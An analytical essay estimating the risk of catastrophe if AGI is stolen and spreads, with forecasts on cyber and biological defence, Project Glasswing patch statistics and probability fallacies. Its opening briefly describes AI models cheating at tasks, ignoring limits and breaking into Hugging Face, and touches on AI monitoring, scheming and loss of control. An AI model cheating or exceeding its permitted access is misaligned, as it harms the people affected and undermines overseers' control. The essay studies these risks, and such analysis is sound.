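*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* is more hopeful. It describes the faults of current models as "bounded misalignment". A model may cheat at a task or ignore an obvious limit, but its actions still relate to the task, and it does not secretly pursue an unrelated goal of its own. If this remains true, AIs can monitor one another without conspiring, and people can catch more failures by adding monitors. The essay does not rule out scheming in more capable systems. It expects faults either to grow or to shrink as AI helps build its successors,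 and is optimistic that developers can make them shrink if they invest enough.

Even on the hopeful view, an AGI that is fairly safe with the company that made it could be dangerous with a thief who copied it. The thief would have to build his own monitoring, and he might damage the model's good behaviour when he trains it to stop refusing requests. Even careful companies already have accidents. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which OpenAI did not intend.

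The spread of AGI adds most to the risk from reckless use if careful developers can control AGI but careless ones can't. If nobody can control it, the first developer may cause the catastrophe before any thief does. If almost anyone can control it, careless holders will do limited damage. If, for illustration, there is a 20% chance that nobody can control AGI, a 30% chance that only careful developers can, and a 50% chance that almost anyone can, then theft and leaks could add at most 30 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe from reckless use, however many holders there were. Someone who puts the chance that only careful developers can control AGI at 5% has little reason to fear careless thieves, and should worry more about people who would use an obedient AGI to kill.

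## Whether defences could contain the harm

If attackers and defenders both have AGI, how well the defenders could stop an attack depends on its kind. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but the world may wait most of a year for a vaccine against a new disease.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

Attackers usually break into computers through flaws, mistakes that let an outsider do something the software's owner did not intend. An AI looks for flaws in much the same way whether its user wants to repair or exploit them. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model had also worked out how to exploit many of them without human guidance. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known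 for its security.

Once an AI has found a flaw, the defender has more work left than the attacker. Someone has to confirm the flaw, tell the software's maintainers, and write and test a patch. Each user then remains exposed until they install it. WannaCry, for example, spread two months after Microsoft issued a patch.

Operators often install security patches most slowly where an attack could hurt the most people, and an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. Browsers get frequent updates, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that power and water systems can go without patches for years or decades. Their operators may be unable to stop the equipment, the software's maker may have gone out of business, or other machines may need the old version.

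Defenders have some advantages too. They can scan their code before releasing it, and a patch for a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. They can also make a single flaw less useful to an intruder, for example by requiring a second proof of identity at login. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI will eventually make software much safer, but only after a dangerous period in which people find flaws faster than they patch them.

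### What Project Glasswing has achieved

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's attempt to give defenders a head start. The company gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. Within about a month, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June. In October the company merged the project into a larger programme for security professionals, with three levels of access. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet members at the highest level, who are allowed to test systems such as power grids.

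The partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 of these were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports just over 9,300 patches, about one for every 14 flaws. Only 33 organisations supplied data, so the ratio for the whole project could differ.

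Anthropic's separate figures for open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, show that checking and patching flaws lag behind finding them. By 2 November, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, many without an outside check, and knew of patches for 629 (Anthropic, 2026).

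*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic had counted 421 patches by early September. Maintainers therefore completed about 26 a week over the next two months. At that rate, they would need more than three years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

Many of the flaws are less serious than Anthropic's model, Claude, rated them. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed the other nine.

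VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works, sells information about software flaws and is openly sceptical of Glasswing. It found 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic claims 629. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained about missing details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). VulnCheck also counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. This may be because most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or because defenders patched them in time.

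The ledger lists more than 1,600 findings as duplicates. VulnCheck had warned that other people would find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. If other researchers can find these flaws, attackers can find them too.

Organisations that can patch their own code have done better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a $35 million fund that Anthropic launched in August to help secure open-source software. An AGI could probably write and test most patches, but maintainers would still have to trust its work and operators would still have to install the patches.

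Experts expect faster AI progress to make cybercrime worse overall. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert forecasts that Americans will report $70 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. Such losses would fall far short of a catastrophe. That would probably require an attack on power or water systems, where patches are slowest to arrive.

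### Why biological defence is slower

A contagious disease spreads by itself, while defenders have to identify it, develop, test and manufacture a vaccine or treatment, and deliver that to as many as eight billion people. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think attackers have a strong advantage in biology.

The Covid-19 vaccines were developed faster than any before them, but they still took most of 2020. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. No Western regulator approved a Covid-19 vaccine until December, by which time more than a million people had died. Most of the delay came from trials and manufacturing, which AGI could probably speed up less than design.

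Suppose doctors recognise a new disease when 100 people have caught it, and the total doubles every week. An international vaccine coalition aims to produce a new vaccine in 100 days. By then, the total would be 100 × 2^(100/7), or about 2 million. If doctors noticed the disease four weeks later, the vaccine would arrive after about 32 million people had caught it. If they noticed it at 100 cases and people then slowed its spread so that the total doubled every two weeks, about 14,000 would have caught it by the time the vaccine arrived.

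Companies that make DNA to order can prevent some attacks by checking who the customer is and whether the sequence belongs to a known dangerous organism. This screening costs little compared with fighting an epidemic, but nearly every supplier has to take part, because a customer refused by one company can try another. Screening also can't stop someone who already has the organism.

If an attack happens, early detection gives the other defences more time. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar germs in sewage or in samples from travellers without waiting for hospitals to notice unusual patients. In the example above, each week of earlier detection halves the number of people who catch the disease before the vaccine arrives.

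Good masks and air filters can work against an airborne disease that nobody has identified yet, so governments can buy them in advance. They matter most for the people who keep power, water and food supplies running, because losing those supplies could kill many people whom the disease would have spared. They help less against diseases that spread in other ways, and masks only work if people wear them.

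People can't avoid one another indefinitely, and a vaccine can protect them when they meet. But a vaccine is usually the last defence to become available, and it may never exist. Scientists identified HIV in the early 1980s and still have no vaccine against it. Governments can shorten the wait by keeping vaccine factories ready and by funding vaccines that work against whole families of viruses.

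### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the risk for 2028 of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. It also asked how that risk would change if AI had certain abilities. The table gives the median expert's answers from the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The last column is a calculation that assumes the risk is the same each year and independent of other years.

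| Assumption | Yearly risk | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but the three protections below are in place | 0.4% | 4% |

The protections are closed model weights, safeguards that are hard to get round, and a legal requirement for DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% figure is best compared with the 1.25% figure, because both assume that AI can help half of non-experts. On these estimates, the protections would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds.

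The forecast is encouraging about protection in general but less so about a world where AGI has spread. If somebody stole and published the weights, the only protection left would be the screening of DNA orders, and the risk would presumably be between 0.4% and 1.25% a year. The forecast therefore supports keeping weights secure more than relying on other defences after a theft.

The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model matched a top team on the virology test in April 2025, though most participants had not expected this until after 2030. The yearly risk is not necessarily 1.5% now, because the experts might have treated a pass as weaker evidence that AI could help a real attacker if they had known it would come so soon.

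A later survey produced lower estimates. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts how likely it was that an outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. They put the question before and after showing respondents the results of the laboratory trial in which AI did not clearly help novices. Among the 65 who answered both times, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them.

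The group also estimated how the results of a future trial might change their forecast. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate would be 0.7%. If half the novices succeeded, it would be 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that the 2025 experts gave when they assumed AI could help half of non-experts make influenza.

The medians don't show how widely participants disagreed. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is 200 times higher. Both surveys asked about language models in 2028, not about AGI without safeguards, and an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would fall well short of a catastrophe. The surveys are therefore better evidence of which defences experts consider useful than of how dangerous AGI would be.

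### Deterring states and small groups

Governments often prevent attacks by threatening to punish the attacker. This can work against states, which have cities, armies and leaders who want to stay in power. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore rely on deterrence for rival superpowers but not for terrorists, who may be willing to die.

Some small groups can be deterred. A rebel movement may want to govern a territory someday, and criminals want to live to spend their money. Governments can also threaten the states that shelter or supply such groups. Deterrence would work least well against people like the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, who wanted the apocalypse. Aum attacked sooner because it expected a police raid.

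A defence that made a biological attack likely to fail could persuade some terrorists to keep to guns and bombs, even if they do not fear punishment. It would have less effect on a group as persistent as Aum.

Deterrence also requires knowing who attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to make attacks harder to trace, which would tempt some states to attack in secret and might lead others to retaliate against the wrong country. Threats also do little to prevent recklessness, because a government that believes its AGI is safe does not expect to cause a disaster or be punished for one.

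### Protection by the first developers' AGI

The first developers of AGI will probably have far more chips than a thief, along with newer models and the staff who built them. One could argue that their AGI would protect everyone else by finding software flaws before attackers do, watching for attacks and designing treatments quickly. Glasswing is an early version of this idea, in which the leading developer lends its best model to defenders while others catch up.

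The defender's advantage in numbers is large, but it shrinks when there are many targets to protect. At the prices used earlier, $1 billion a year pays for about 4,800 copies of an AGI, while a crime syndicate with $1 million could run almost five. But if the defender has to guard 5,000 power and water companies, it has only about one copy for each, and the syndicate can use all of its copies against a single company. The defender does better if the companies use the same software, because one patch then protects many of them.

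A developer can't protect people who don't cooperate. It can tell a hospital about a flaw, but it has no right to change the hospital's computers without permission. It can design a vaccine, but other organisations have to test and manufacture it. Governments could grant the developer more authority, but an AGI with access to everyone's computers and the power to watch for attackers would create the concentration of power that Davidson and Hadshar fear.

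Better technology does not guarantee a good defence. In the 1980s the United States began the Strategic Defense Initiative, which was meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues note that attack kept its advantage over defence despite heavy spending on the project.

Defences have to hold in every domain because an attacker can choose the weapon, and Barnett and Scher single out biology as a domain where attack seems much easier than defence. Suppose defenders have a 95% chance of keeping up with attackers in each of five domains. If these chances are independent, the probability of keeping up in all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the chance in one domain is only 50%, the combined probability falls to about 41%, and spending more on the other four could never raise it above 50%.

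The main reply is that attackers face obstacles outside computing. Suppose a biological attacker has an independent 30% chance of success at each of four steps: getting materials, doing the laboratory work, avoiding discovery and spreading the disease. The whole plan then has a 0.8% chance of success (0.3⁴). An AGI that made the laboratory work certain to succeed would more than triple this chance, to 2.7%, but most attempts would still fail.

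The later survey partly supports this reply. The participants assumed that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, but their estimate of the epidemic risk only roughly doubled. They apparently thought that something other than laboratory skill would still stop most attackers, or that most of the risk came from people who didn't need the help.

The reply is weaker the more obstacles AGI removes. If AGI made two of the four steps certain, the attacker's chance would be 9%, and eight such attempts would be more likely than not to produce at least one success. Most of the obstacles are also absent from cyberattacks, where an AI can do nearly everything. Defenders face physical obstacles too. Even if an AGI designed a vaccine in an afternoon, factories would still need time to make it.

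### What defenders could build in six months

Open-weight models trailed the most capable models by about four to seven months in 2026, which gives a rough idea of the length of the "adaptation buffer" that Toner wants governments to use. SecurityBrief US reported that Anthropic thought other developers might match Mythos Preview's cyber skills within six to 12 months.

Mythos Preview became available to defenders in April 2026. If open models were six to seven months behind it, anyone could have had similar abilities by October or November. By 2 November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. They may have patched the worst ones first, but that lead was too short for them to patch most of the flaws, even with advance warning and a company willing to pay for help.

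The table gives a rough judgement of what governments and companies could do in about six months, and what would take years.

| Defence | In about six months | Over several years |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Patch the worst flaws in common programs | Replace old control systems in power and water plants |
| DNA screening | Require it in countries that already have a law ready | Bring in suppliers in nearly every country |
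| Early detection | Test more samples at existing sites | Build a worldwide monitoring network |
| Protective equipment | Distribute existing masks to essential workers | Build more factories and fit air filters in most public buildings |
| Vaccines | Design candidates and start early trials | Develop vaccines against whole families of viruses |

Buterin and Toner already want most of the measures in the last column, and these would be useful against natural epidemics and ordinary criminals even if AGI never arrived. But governments would have to start them before an AI with the dangerous ability appeared, and forecasts of when that will happen are unreliable. A government that had planned to start on the date when most of the institute's participants expected AI to match top virologists would have started at least five years too late.

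## How probable the whole chain is

How much governments should spend on such defences depends partly on how likely they are to need them. Catastrophe comes by this route only if all five links hold, so its probability is the product of five others:

P(catastrophe) = P(H) × P(L | H) × P(S | H, L) × P(M | H, L, S) × P(F | H, L, S, M)

H means that several developers hold AGI, L that at least one of them loses it, S that it spreads, M that some holder misuses it or runs it recklessly, and F that defences fail. The vertical bar means "given that", so P(M | H, L, S) is the chance of misuse or recklessness given that several developers hold AGI, at least one has lost it, and it has spread. All five probabilities must cover the same period, such as the ten years after the first AGI. Having more developers raises P(L | H), and having more holders raises P(M | H, L, S).

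The table works out two cases. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them.

| Link | High case | Low case | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers hold AGI | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| At least one loses it | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| It spreads | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Some holder misuses it or runs it recklessly | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 |
| Defences fail | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| All five | about 32% | about 0.1% | about 330 |

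Misuse accounts for more of the difference than any other link. Changing only that number in the high case, from 0.7 to 0.1, reduces the total from 32% to 4.5%. The two links about developers together make a threefold difference, while the last three make almost a hundredfold difference. Two people could therefore agree completely about the companies' security and still disagree about whether catastrophe is a serious possibility or a remote one.

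The evidence supports fairly high probabilities for the first two links, because the leading companies are close together and probably can't keep out a determined state. Spread is also likely if open models stay only months behind, though most of it would then happen without theft. The last two links are very uncertain. Few people want mass death, and AI gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory, but nobody has tested an AGI. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* predicts that AI will help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because cheap programming would let companies repair flaws without giving up new features, but is less confident about biology.

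If we give the two cases equal weight, the probability is about 16%, nearly all of it from the high case. If we consider the low case nine times as likely as the high case, the probability is still about 3%.

### When multiplication understates the risk

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate, and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 1.6% overall. Yudkowsky points out in *The multiple stage fallacy* that once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of success, but prediction markets put it at 74%. In a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky suggests that Silver had judged the later stages by his original opinion of Trump, when he should have asked what he would think of a Trump who had already won the earlier ones.

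Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* gives the example of Sally Clark, an Englishwoman convicted of murdering her two baby sons partly because of a similar mistake. An expert witness squared the probability of one unexplained death and told the court that the chance of two in such a family was 1 in 73 million. This assumed that the deaths were independent, although an inherited illness could have caused both. An appeal court overturned her conviction in 2003.

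The links in the AGI argument may also share a cause. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that each link has a 90% chance of holding if it is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Each link then has a 50% chance overall. The chance that five links all hold is about 30%, because they tend to hold or fail together, whereas multiplying their separate chances gives only 3%. Learning that several developers had built AGI would raise the chance of a loss from 50% to 82%, because it would be strong evidence of fast progress.

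Shared causes can also reduce the risk. A theft that governments noticed might frighten them into improving their defences, which would make the last link less likely.

The product also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. In the low case, the chance that a theft leads to wide spread is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%. If there is also an independent 50% chance that a developer publishes an equally capable model, the chance of wide spread rises to 54%, and the total chance of catastrophe rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%. A state that steals AGI might also run it recklessly without passing it on. If there were a 5% chance of this, and a 50% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, this route would add another 0.6 percentage points.

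The risk also grows over time, because once AGI has spread, it stays spread, and somebody can try to misuse it every year. If the low case's figures for misuse and failed defences apply to each year separately, the yearly risk is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, and the risk over 20 years is 33%. Multiplying this by the 4.8% chance that AGI spreads gives 1.6%, about 17 times the original figure.

### When a vivid story overstates it

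In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability because the invasion made a break easier to imagine. But an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

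Yudkowsky's story of the French intelligence service could mislead people in the same way. Once readers have pictured spies stealing an AGI, it can seem natural that the spies would pass it to French companies and that one of the companies would run it carelessly. The theft would only make those events possible, and the spies would still have good reasons to keep their copy secret. A reader who finds every step likely can also overestimate the chance that all of them happen. If each of five steps has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all five is about 33%.

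People can also choose the number of steps to suit the answer they want. Yudkowsky warns that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which someone who wants an event to seem likely lists many ways it could happen. With ten independent routes, for example, raising the estimate for each from 2% to 10% raises the chance of at least one from 18% to 65%. Neither a long chain nor a long list of routes is a fallacy in itself, but small errors in the same direction can add up to a large one.

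### Published estimates

Surveys provide a partial check on these calculations, though none covered this exact chain. The one that comes closest to covering misuse is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025 the researchers asked 272 experts to rate the AI risks they knew about, over three rounds in which the experts could read one another's reasons and change their answers. One of the risks was the use of AI to develop cyber weapons, develop or improve other weapons, or use weapons to cause mass harm.

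In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about catastrophe from AI in general. It defined a catastrophe as an event in which AI leads to the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. National security experts answered a question with a lower threshold in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the future of national security*.

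| Survey | What would have to happen | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks cause, for example, over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses by 2030 | 21% on average if nobody adds AI-specific precautions; 12% with pragmatic ones |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid AI progress | An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | Median expert: 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |
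| Forecasting Research Institute, slow AI progress | The same | Median expert: 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
| Institute for Security and Technology | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people | 40% of respondents gave it at least a 5% chance |

The 21% figure is less alarming than it looks, because a cyberattack that cost $100 billion would count even if nobody died. The question also covers governments that use their own AI-guided weapons, with no theft or spread involved. Saeri and colleagues warn that the numbers summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated forecasts. The experts may also have overestimated small probabilities, since even with pragmatic precautions they gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, including exposure to toxic content and unequal performance across social groups.

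The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold of a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people, is much higher than the one used here. Its figures also cover every way AI could cause such a catastrophe, so the median expert's estimate for misuse alone on that scale can't exceed 5% by 2050, even with rapid progress. The risk of an event that kills a few million people is presumably higher, but most of the national security experts put the chance of ten million deaths from AI below 5%.

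The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that a smaller AI-driven disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, will happen by the end of 2050. Most forecasters expected the cause to be faults in critical infrastructure, cyberattacks or military systems, and thought deliberate use of AI as a weapon less likely than any of these. The institute's baseline of 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic was also for a smaller disaster.

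On these figures, a reasonable estimate of the chance of a catastrophe that follows the whole chain is a few percent over the coming decades. Estimates from well under 1% to more than 10% are defensible, depending mainly on what someone believes about misuse and defence.

### Testing the three meanings of "default"

If nobody intervenes, AGI would probably spread widely, because developers would continue to publish models only months behind the best ones. It is harder to show that catastrophe would follow. Even if each of the first three links had a 90% chance, misuse and failed defences would each need a chance of about 83% to make catastrophe more likely than not. Neither the record of terrorist groups nor the laboratory trial supports numbers that high, although an AGI could make both poor guides to the risk.

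The claim that catastrophe is the most probable outcome, given what people are likely to do, is even weaker. The probabilities of the five links would have to average about 87%, and they are too low even in the high case. Governments are also likely to act. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The US government has already restricted foreign nationals' access to two models after their release.

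Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that nobody will know how to control the first AGI may still expect catastrophe, but in that case the first developer could cause it without any theft.

Governments and companies should still plan for a catastrophe of this kind. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the website of the study by Saeri and colleagues, says most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". A much smaller chance would also justify planning, because even a 0.1% chance of an event that kills ten million people amounts to an expected loss of 10,000 lives.

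Such a loss easily justifies screening DNA orders and keeping criminals away from model weights. But it doesn't justify every precaution, because some, such as a merged American project or a threat to bomb data centres, could create a greater danger than they removed.

### Other ways AGI could end badly

Several writers think AGI is more likely to end badly in some other way. Barnett and Scher consider loss of control inside the leading developer the default result of building superintelligence soon, and this could happen without theft, spread or anyone who wants to cause harm. A seizure of power requires only a few people who already have access. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* warns that governments could use AI systems to pursue their opponents, since such systems would not leak, blow the whistle or resign. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that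 two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. War could also come before AGI has spread to anyone, and 54% of the national security experts expect AI to make escalation between the United States and China more likely.

Saeri and colleagues allow a rough comparison, because they asked about catastrophe in the same way for every risk.

| Source of catastrophe by 2030 | No new precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
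|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These experts considered misuse at least as likely as the alternatives. But the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, which for weapons and cyberattacks range from 15% to 27.5%. The categories also overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under either of the first two, so adding the rows would count the same disaster twice.

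*It’s 2030 and we fucked up*, published on the blog Windows on Theory in July 2026, guesses that if AGI turns out badly, the likeliest form is a "hot mess" with no single cause. The essay compares this to the First World War, which nobody intended to become a four-year global conflict. In its example, people blame AI for job losses and turn against it. A terrorist group then uses AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and stops the public release of new models, so only the companies' own researchers and the security services can use the best ones. China gives up open-source models and starts a secret programme, and the two countries come to fear each other. Eventually one believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

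The essay gives no probability for this and is optimistic overall. A category that includes every combination of problems is also more likely to be judged the most probable than a narrower one. But the example shows that the five-link chain leaves out a route to catastrophe. Defences contain the terrorist attack, which breaks the chain at its last link, but the way governments react still leads to catastrophe.

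Precautions against one danger can therefore increase the total risk. If a government took over every AI company, and this reduced the risk of catastrophic misuse from 5% to 2% but raised the risk of a catastrophic war from 3% to 7%, the world would be worse off, assuming the two were equally bad. But some catastrophes may be worse than others. Humanity would probably recover from an epidemic that killed millions, but might never recover from losing control of a superintelligence or from a permanent dictatorship.

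### What would change the estimates

New evidence may not quickly narrow disagreement about AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics and worried experts looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would narrow their disagreement about the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The median pair disagreed by 22.7 percentage points. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points in expectation.

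Each step in this chain is a narrower question than AI risk in general, so evidence may change estimates of its probability more. The table lists the evidence that would probably matter most.

| Link | Evidence that would raise the estimate | Evidence that would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Several developers hold AGI | Rivals match each major advance within months | One developer pulls more than a year ahead |
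| At least one loses it | A confirmed theft of a leading company's closed weights | Independent tests in which skilled state hackers repeatedly fail to reach the weights |
| It spreads | A thief sells or publishes a stolen model, or open models catch up | Leading Chinese and American developers stop publishing capable models |
| Some holder misuses it or runs it recklessly | Novices with newer AI succeed far more often in a laboratory trial, or police uncover serious plots that relied on AI | A larger trial with much better models again finds little benefit |
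| Defences fail | The backlog of unrepaired flaws keeps growing, or a new outbreak spreads for months before anyone has a vaccine | Operators repair power and water systems within weeks, and nearly every DNA supplier screens its orders |

A confirmed theft would raise the probability of the second link from 0.4 to 1, which would multiply the low case by 2.5. A trial whose results raised the estimated chance of misuse from 0.1 to 0.5 would multiply it by five. Researchers can run such a trial with harmless organisms and without waiting for a disaster, but companies and intelligence services hold the best evidence about theft and have reasons to keep it secret.
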